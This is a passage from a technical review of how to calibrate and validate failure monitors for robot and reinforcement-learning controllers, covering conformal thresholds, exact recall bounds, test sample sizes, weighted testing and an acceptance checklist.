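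Setting a new threshold from successful runs in the new conditions helps, but someone has to notice the change and collect those runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that some flagged successes were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. That standard may be fair for a particular robot, but developers should set it before the test, because relabelling false alarms as failures afterwards raises a monitor's score even though the monitor hasn't changed.

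FIPER's simulated tests can be used to check how closely novelty and failure match, because the researchers altered the scene in some runs, for example by changing the size of the blocks. A perfect novelty detector would raise an alarm in every altered run and in no others. The table gives its performance, calculated from the success rates in altered and unaltered scenes.

| Task | Failures in unaltered scenes | Successes in altered scenes | Balanced accuracy of the perfect change detector | Balanced accuracy of FIPER |
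|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 11 of 140 | 171 of 260 | 63% | 66% |
| Stacking | 80 of 464 | 216 of 336 | 59% | 73% |
| Pushing a T | 90 of 196 | 44 of 104 | 56% | 71% |

The perfect change detector would miss nearly half the failures in the third task and raise a false alarm in about two-thirds of the successful runs in the first two tasks. FIPER does better because it also detects trouble that develops during a run. For example, a robot in an ordinary scene can make a small error that puts it in an unfamiliar position, where it makes a larger error.

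Some kinds of novelty also lead to failure far more often than others. *VLA-Scope* (2026) tested a robot controller under several kinds of change, with 200 runs of each. The controller failed in 77.5% of runs with a changed camera and 27.5% of runs with a changed layout. A monitor that correctly flagged every changed-layout run as new would therefore give a false alarm about failure in nearly three-quarters of them.

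The monitor in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) passes each anomaly to a vision-language model, which discards those it classifies as harmless. This filter can reduce false alarms, but it may also discard a real failure, and it can't catch failures that weren't flagged as anomalies.

### What a few failures add

Some researchers question whether developers should train monitors without failure data. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) argues that developers can often collect failures easily during training and use them to improve a monitor. Late-training episodes are one source of these failures.

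*VLA-Scope* also provides the strongest direct comparison here, though it tested the detection of unusual inputs rather than the prediction of failures. On the same 1,900 inputs, a classifier trained on both normal and unusual examples had an area under the ROC curve of 0.945, compared with 0.818 for a method that used only normal examples and measured each input's similarity to the closest one. The gap probably overstates the benefit of unusual examples, because the second method was also much simpler.

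*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares its monitor with 12 others at predicting actual failures on both familiar and new tasks. The other monitors include STAC, FIPER's plan score and SAFE, a classifier trained on failures. But the researchers also gave the anomaly detectors examples of failures, to match the information used by their own method, so the results do not show how well those detectors would work with safe episodes alone.

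A dozen failures may be enough to train a useful monitor. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor for a real robot's stove task was trained on at most 11 failures. It caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. The area under its ROC curve was 0.84, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00, so the monitor could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

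A monitor that learns from past failures may do poorly on a new kind of failure. *ActProbe* (2026) warns that classifiers trained on a policy's internal features overfit and do worse on unseen tasks. An anomaly monitor does not rely on examples of known failures, so it is a sensible complement to a classifier. A developer could use the classifier for known kinds of failure and the anomaly score for unfamiliar situations, and divide the permitted false-alarm rate between them.

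### Calibrating on unsafe episodes

Conformal calibration can limit a monitor's misses if developers apply it to unsafe episodes. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for systems such as a driver alert that warns when another car is about to come too close.

Suppose a higher score means more danger, and the developers have scores for n unsafe episodes that they did not use for training. They set the threshold at the lowest of these scores, and the monitor raises an alarm at or above it. If a new unsafe episode is exchangeable with the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1. The monitor misses it only if it has the lowest score of all, so

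$$\Pr(\text{miss}) \leq \frac{1}{n+1}$$

A 5% limit on missed unsafe episodes needs 19 unsafe episodes, and a 1% limit needs 99. The same numbers of safe episodes are enough for the same limits on false alarms. If 1 in 10,000 runs is unsafe, collecting 19 safe episodes takes about 19 runs, while collecting 19 unsafe ones takes about 190,000.

With too few unsafe episodes, the monitor can guarantee a limit on its miss rate only by raising more alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that a rule based on the order of the scores must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + T)ε if it uses T unsafe examples and has a miss rate of at most ε. The table shows this bound for a 5% limit on misses.

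| Unsafe episodes | Limit on misses from the lowest-score rule | Minimum false-alarm rate for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 95% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 50% |
| 19 | 5% | 0% |
| 99 | 1% | 0% |

The monitor's false alarm rate depends on how well its score separates safe episodes from unsafe ones, so a minimum of zero does not guarantee few false alarms. With a random score and 19 unsafe episodes, the rule would flag about 95% of safe episodes.

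More unsafe episodes allow a less extreme threshold. Setting the threshold at the k-th lowest score among n unsafe episodes limits the miss rate to k/(n + 1), so with the 59 collisions from SMARLA's highway test, the third-lowest score would limit it to 3/60, or 5%. If the 19 collisions that SMARLA missed all stayed below its 50% threshold, the new threshold would be below 50% and would probably produce more false alarms than the original 46.

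The limit applies to the average miss rate over the sets of unsafe episodes the developers might have drawn. If many teams each calibrated a monitor on their own 19 episodes, about 38% of the monitors would have a true miss rate above 5%. Certifying a particular monitor with high confidence takes more episodes.

Luo and colleagues argue that the average suits an individual driver, who is unlikely to have more than one collision. They concede that it is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, because misses can cluster. A monitor with a blind spot in fog, for example, could miss several collisions on the same morning.

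The limit also assumes the same mix of failures in service, which search-generated and late-training failures may not provide.

### Where the failures come back in

Researchers can also use failures to choose a monitor's settings, even if they train it only on safe episodes. Römer and colleagues tried 150 combinations of window length (1 to 50 steps) and threshold type (three options), then gave each method the combination that performed best across all the tasks. Their performance measure combines accuracy with early detection, so calculating it requires failed runs. Developers with only safe episodes could train FIPER and set its thresholds, but they could not choose a combination in the same way.

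Developers who have only safe episodes cannot measure a monitor's recall. Ninety-nine safe episodes are enough to set a 5% limit on false alarms, but the monitor might catch nine in ten violations or one in twenty. Training on safe episodes alone leaves any unsafe episodes the developers do have available for testing, and recall cannot be measured without them.

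## How many unsafe episodes validation needs

SMARLA caught all 99 violations in its Cart-Pole test, but a monitor that misses 1% of violations would also catch all 99 about 37% of the time. Validation therefore has to establish a lower limit on recall, and the highest limit a test can establish depends on how many unsafe episodes it includes.

### The exact bound on recall

Suppose a monitor's true recall is R and the n unsafe test episodes are independent. The chance that it catches all of them is Rⁿ. The 95% lower bound R_L is the recall at which such a good result would have only a 5% chance:

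$$R_L^{\,n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R_L = 0.05^{1/n}$$

This gives 97.0% for 99 catches out of 99 and 97.8% for 132 out of 132. If the monitor catches only c of the n episodes, the bound comes from the chance of catching c or more:

$$\sum_{j=c}^{n} \binom{n}{j} R_L^{\,j} (1-R_L)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. If developers repeated the whole test many times, the bound would exceed the true recall in at most 5% of the repetitions.

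SMARLA caught 40 of 59 collisions in Highway Driving, which gives a lower bound of about 56% on its detection rate. A two-sided 95% interval, which adds an upper bound, runs from about 54% to 79%. The false-alarm estimate from the same test is much more precise, between 3.6% and 6.5%, because the test included 941 safe episodes.

The usual margin of error, based on a bell curve, fails when the measured recall R is 100%. Its standard error, the square root of R(1 − R)/n, is then zero, which would imply no uncertainty about the Cart-Pole monitor's recall. For this reason, *CORE-RL* (Santhosh GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a method for certifying controllers supplied as black boxes, uses the exact bound.

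*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) criticises the Clopper–Pearson bound as loose, which can make a test longer than necessary. However, the bound is not loose when the monitor catches every unsafe episode. For example, a monitor with 97.0% recall has a 5% chance of catching 99 out of 99.

Small tests are also weak evidence that one monitor is better than another. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of two robot policies, which succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and 11 of 17. Despite the gap of 19 percentage points, there was an 11% probability that the policy with the lower score was actually better.

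### Sample sizes for a target recall

Developers can use the same formula to plan a test. The table shows how many unsafe episodes they need for 95% confidence, depending on how many misses they allow. The last column assumes a controller that fails once in 110,000 episodes, like the median humanoid controller in Uesato and colleagues' study.

| Recall to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses | Random episodes needed, no misses |
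|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 3.2 million |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 6.5 million |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 33 million |

For the humanoid, random testing would take about 2.6 years to produce 299 falls. The highway controller fails so often that 299 collisions would take only about 5,100 episodes. But SMARLA's highway training and test sets together contain 281 collisions, too few to show 99% recall even if developers used all of them for testing.

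The shortest test, which allows no misses in 299 unsafe episodes, often rejects good monitors. A monitor with a true recall of 99.9% has a 26% chance of failing it. If the developers plan for 473 unsafe episodes and allow one miss, that chance drops to about 8%.

Evaluators have to choose the number of unsafe episodes and the number of misses allowed before the test. Suppose they plan to run 299 episodes with no misses allowed, see one miss, and then extend the test to 473 episodes with one miss allowed. A monitor with a recall of exactly 99% would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

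### Confidence in one monitor

Conformal calibration seems to need far fewer unsafe episodes, since 19 are enough to keep the miss rate, averaged over possible calibration sets, at or below 5%. The one monitor that the developers install may still miss more than 5% of unsafe episodes.

If developers set the threshold at the lowest score among n unsafe episodes, the monitor's true miss rate exceeds ε only if none of those episodes came from the lowest-scoring fraction ε of all unsafe episodes. This happens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same formula as for a test without misses.

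| Unsafe episodes used to set the threshold | Limit on the average miss rate | Chance that this monitor misses more than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5.0% | 38% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 21% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |

Luo and colleagues use the 30-episode case to explain why they chose an average guarantee. They point out that even if a fixed warning system detects all 30 dangerous situations, nobody can prove with high confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of such situations. The exact lower bound on its recall is 90.5%.

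High confidence in one particular monitor requires about three times as many unsafe episodes as a guarantee that holds on average. The 59 episodes used for calibration can't also serve as a test, because setting the threshold at their lowest score ensures that the monitor flags all 59.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) had to set aside 10 unsafe trajectories to calibrate a random forest, though it could otherwise have used them for training. With only 10, calibration cannot guarantee an average miss rate below about 9%.

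### Separating training, tuning and testing

The bound is valid only if the developers finalized the monitor before they saw the test results, so they need three sets of episodes.

| Set | Purpose | Suitable unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fit the classifier | Any realistic failures, including late-training and search-generated ones |
| Tuning | Choose the features, alarm rule and threshold | Failures of the final policy, as close to operating conditions as possible |
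| Final test | Measure recall and the false-alarm rate once | Failures of the final policy under operating conditions, or a sample with known weights |

Variants of one failure have to stay in the same set. Suppose a search produced 60 failures in 12 groups of five near-copies, and developers randomly assigned 30% of the failures to the test set. On average, about 99% of the test failures would have a near-copy in the training or tuning data.

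Near-duplicate episodes in the test set also weaken the bound, because it assumes that episodes are independent. If the 99 Cart-Pole violations had been 33 groups of three identical ones, the lower bound would be 91.3% instead of 97.0%. SMARLA's test episodes started from random states, so duplication is probably not a serious problem for its results. Santhosh GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new random disturbances for every episode to make the episodes independent.

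### SMARLA's choice of threshold

Zolfagharian and colleagues did not fully separate tuning from testing. They compared nine combinations of three thresholds and three alarm rules on the same 1,000 episodes per task that produced their main results. The combination they preferred may have done well on those episodes partly by chance.

A union bound limits how much this could matter. If each of the nine bounds has at most a 0.05/9 chance of failing, all nine hold together with at least 95% confidence, including the one for the chosen combination. This correction lowers the bound from 97.0% to 94.9% for Cart-Pole and from 97.8% to 96.1% for Mountain-Car, and it widens the highway interval to about 49–83%.

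The true effect was probably smaller. The researchers might well have chosen the same threshold and alarm rule without looking at the test, because 50% is the conventional default and their safety argument for the alarm rule did not depend on the results. The forest was also trained on separate episodes, so the comparison can't have trained it to recognise the test violations.

The choice of bucket width is harder to assess because Zolfagharian and colleagues do not state which episodes they used to pick the final width. If they had tried 20 widths with all nine combinations on the test episodes, the corrected Cart-Pole bound would be 92.1%.

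The advice to repeat the threshold comparison for each new system is reasonable for tuning, but anyone who follows it needs another set of episodes for the final test.

Developers who can't decide between a few candidates can take all of them into the final test, but they will need more unsafe episodes. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) describes this approach for robot teams that differ in how much they communicate. It tests the selected candidates on fresh scenarios and uses Clopper–Pearson bounds with a union bound across the candidates. With three monitors and a target recall of 95%, each monitor would have to catch 80 out of 80 violations, compared with 59 out of 59 for a monitor tested alone.

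### Testing on enriched data

Running millions of ordinary episodes to find a few hundred failures is often impossible. Developers can instead run difficult conditions more often than they occur in service, then give each episode a weight that corrects for this. If condition x has probability p(x) in service and q(x) in the test, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The weighted recall, with both sums taken over the unsafe test episodes, is

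$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where a_i is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm in episode i and 0 if it did not.

Uesato and colleagues used such weights to estimate how often a controller fails. They drew starting conditions at random and accepted each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A start with a predicted risk of 1% thus had a 10% chance of being accepted, and one with a risk of 0.01% had a 1% chance. When accepted, the safer start counted ten times as much in the estimate.

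This method needed 750 episodes in the driving task to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value with 95% probability, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. The experiments did not estimate a monitor's recall, but developers could use the same sampling to do so.

An invented example shows what the weights do. Heavy traffic makes up 1% of a car's episodes in service, but half of the test.

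| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes in service | 1% | 99% |
| Test episodes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight of each episode | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Unsafe episodes | 100 | 5 |
| Caught by the monitor | 95 | 3 |

The monitor caught 98 of 105 violations, a raw recall of 93%. The weighted recall is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{95 \times 0.02 + 3 \times 1.98}{100 \times 0.02 + 5 \times 1.98} = \frac{7.84}{11.90} \approx 66\%$$

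The raw figure is misleading because 83% of the failures in service happen in light traffic, where the monitor does worse. An exact interval calculated from 98 out of 105 would run from about 87% to 97% and exclude the weighted estimate.

The weighted estimate is very uncertain because it depends mainly on five episodes. The exact interval for 3 out of 5 is 15% to 95%, so even if the developers knew everything else precisely, the overall recall could be anywhere between about 28% and 95%.

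Oversampling heavy traffic even more makes this worse. Suppose the developers ran 18,000 episodes in heavy traffic and 2,000 in light traffic. They would expect 180 unsafe episodes in heavy traffic and one in light traffic, and that one would account for 83% of the total weight in the recall estimate. A monitor that caught 171 of the 180 would have an estimated recall of 99% if it also caught the unsafe light-traffic episode and 16% if it missed it.

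There is also a 37% chance that the light-traffic runs would contain no failures. The developers would then calculate a recall of 95% from heavy traffic alone, with an interval of about 91% to 98%, and could not tell from the result that most kinds of service failure were missing. A report on a weighted test should therefore give the number of unsafe episodes in each condition and the heaviest episode's share of the total weight.

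Sampling can adapt as results come in. Marchant (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, developed a method for evaluating classifiers when only one item in a million belongs to the rare class. It repeatedly updates which items a person should label next to make the estimate as precise as possible. An equivalent method for a controller would select which condition to run next.

Weighting cannot correct for conditions missing from the test. If the test includes no fog, q is zero for fog and there are no results to weight. Suppose 10% of failures in service happen in fog, and the monitor catches 95% of the others. Its true recall could be from 85.5%, if it misses every failure in fog, to 95.5%, if it catches them all.

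Setting the weights also requires knowing how often each condition occurs in service, which engineers call the operational profile. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a learned component's error by weighting each input by this profile. They also note that such components often work in open and changing environments, where the profile is hard to determine.

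Failures found by a genetic search usually cannot be weighted, because the search does not draw conditions from a known distribution. Developers can still use them to decide which conditions to sample more often in a separate, weighted test.

### Bounding a failure predictor's errors

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) train a monitor and bound its error rate with the same data, so the bound needs no separate test data. The monitor uses camera or depth images and counts as correct if it raises an alarm before a failure or raises none during a success.

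They use PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to a probability distribution over neural networks instead of a single network. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error in new environments is at most

$$\text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

N is the number of training environments, and D measures how far training moved the distribution from its starting point. Farid and colleagues chose the starting point using a separate set of environments, which keeps D small. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term adds at least 2 percentage points to the training error, and more as D grows.

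The proof assumes that the controller stays fixed and that the training environments are drawn independently from the same distribution as the environments the controller faces in service. Time steps within a run need not be independent, because each run counts as one example.

The method was tested on a drone avoiding obstacles and a robot arm grasping mugs. The drone's monitor used 10,000 environments for the starting point and another 10,000 for the bound, and the arm's monitor used 5,000 for each. The errors in the table include both misses and false alarms.

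| Task | Controller's failure rate | Bound on errors | Errors in simulation | Errors on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best controller | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle controller | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst controller | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

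The bounds are fairly close to the simulated error rates. When the monitor stopped the real drone, the researchers repeated the trial without the monitor to see whether the drone would have crashed. The monitor caught all 11 failures in the drone trials, which gives an exact lower bound of 76% on its recall.

A bound on total errors constrains recall only weakly. With random obstacles, the drone failed in 25.3% of environments and the bound allowed errors in 12.8%. If all those errors were misses, the monitor would miss about half of the failures. Farid and colleagues also construct a case with a 12.5% failure rate in which the predictor with the fewest errors never predicts failure.

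They therefore derive a second bound, which can apply to misses alone. In their drone and grasping tasks, it stayed close to the measured miss rates. But it divides the square-root term above by a cautious estimate of the share of runs that fail. This multiplies the term by about 4 when a quarter of runs fail and by about 1,000 when one run in 1,000 fails. With 10,000 environments, a term of 2 percentage points would become 2,000 percentage points, and the bound would hold even for a monitor that missed every failure.

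Farid and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful guarantees are difficult to obtain for controllers that succeed 99.9% of the time, and may require many training samples. For developers who can simulate more episodes, an ordinary final test is simpler and can give a tighter bound. If the drone's monitor made errors in 10.1% of 10,000 new environments, the exact 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 10.6%, compared with 12.8% from PAC-Bayes.

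### An acceptance checklist

A monitor should pass only if the bound, not just the measured score, meets the requirement. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) proves that with 95% bounds, this rule accepts an inadequate system at most 5% of the time. That limit applies to each attempt separately, so a team that tested 20 monitors that all fell just short of the requirement, each on new episodes, could have a 64% chance of accepting at least one.

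| Check | Accept only if |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The developers set the minimum recall, maximum false-alarm rate, confidence level and allowed misses before the test |
| Versions | The controller, monitor, alarm rule and threshold stayed fixed throughout the test |
| Test episodes | They come from the final policy, and neither they nor their near-copies played any part in training or tuning |
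| Outcomes | Alarms did not end the episodes, or reruns without the monitor supply the missing outcomes |
| Timing | Only alarms that left enough time for the fallback count as catches |
| Recall | The lower bound meets the requirement in every operating condition that needs its own guarantee |
| False alarms | The upper bound meets the requirement, and operators can handle the expected number of alarms in service |
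| Enriched data | The weights are known, no single episode dominates them, and the report lists the untested conditions |
| Attempts | The report counts every monitor that reached the final test, and the bounds allow for all of them |

Separate guarantees for each operating condition require many unsafe episodes. Santhosh GS and colleagues certify a controller at each combination of sensor and actuator noise and approve it only for the combinations that pass. To demonstrate 95% recall in each of five conditions, a monitor would have to be tested on at least 59 violations per condition and catch them all. For all five bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the number rises to 90 per condition, or 450 in total.

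The result applies only to the system and conditions the developers tested. Bensalem and colleagues observe that engineers develop learned components iteratively to keep improving them, so changes after acceptance are normal. Some of these changes require much less work than others.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained controller | The whole validation, because the new policy may fail in different ways; SMARLA also needs new Q-values and probably retraining |
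| New monitor, alarm rule or threshold | The final test; stored episodes will do if the controller is the same and the developers have not used them for tuning |
| Different mix of conditions already tested | The weighted recall and its interval, using the new mix |
| New roads, weather, speeds or sensors | A test under the new conditions |
| Slower fallback | The count of alarms that came in time, using the stored episodes |

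Conditions can also change without anyone deciding to change them. A shift in the alarm rate is a useful early sign of this, because at a low base rate nearly every alarm is false, and the rate should stay steady while conditions do. If a monitor normally raises about 50 alarms per 1,000 episodes, a rise to 80 is very unlikely to be chance. But a steady alarm rate doesn't show that recall is unchanged.

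Missed violations are better evidence, and operators can still observe them in service when alarms hide the outcomes of other episodes. If a controller fails once in 110,000 episodes and its monitor has a recall of at least 95%, a missed violation should occur no more than once in 2.2 million episodes on average. The probability of three in the first million would be about 1%, so seeing three would give the operator good reason to withdraw the acceptance and retest both the controller and the monitor.
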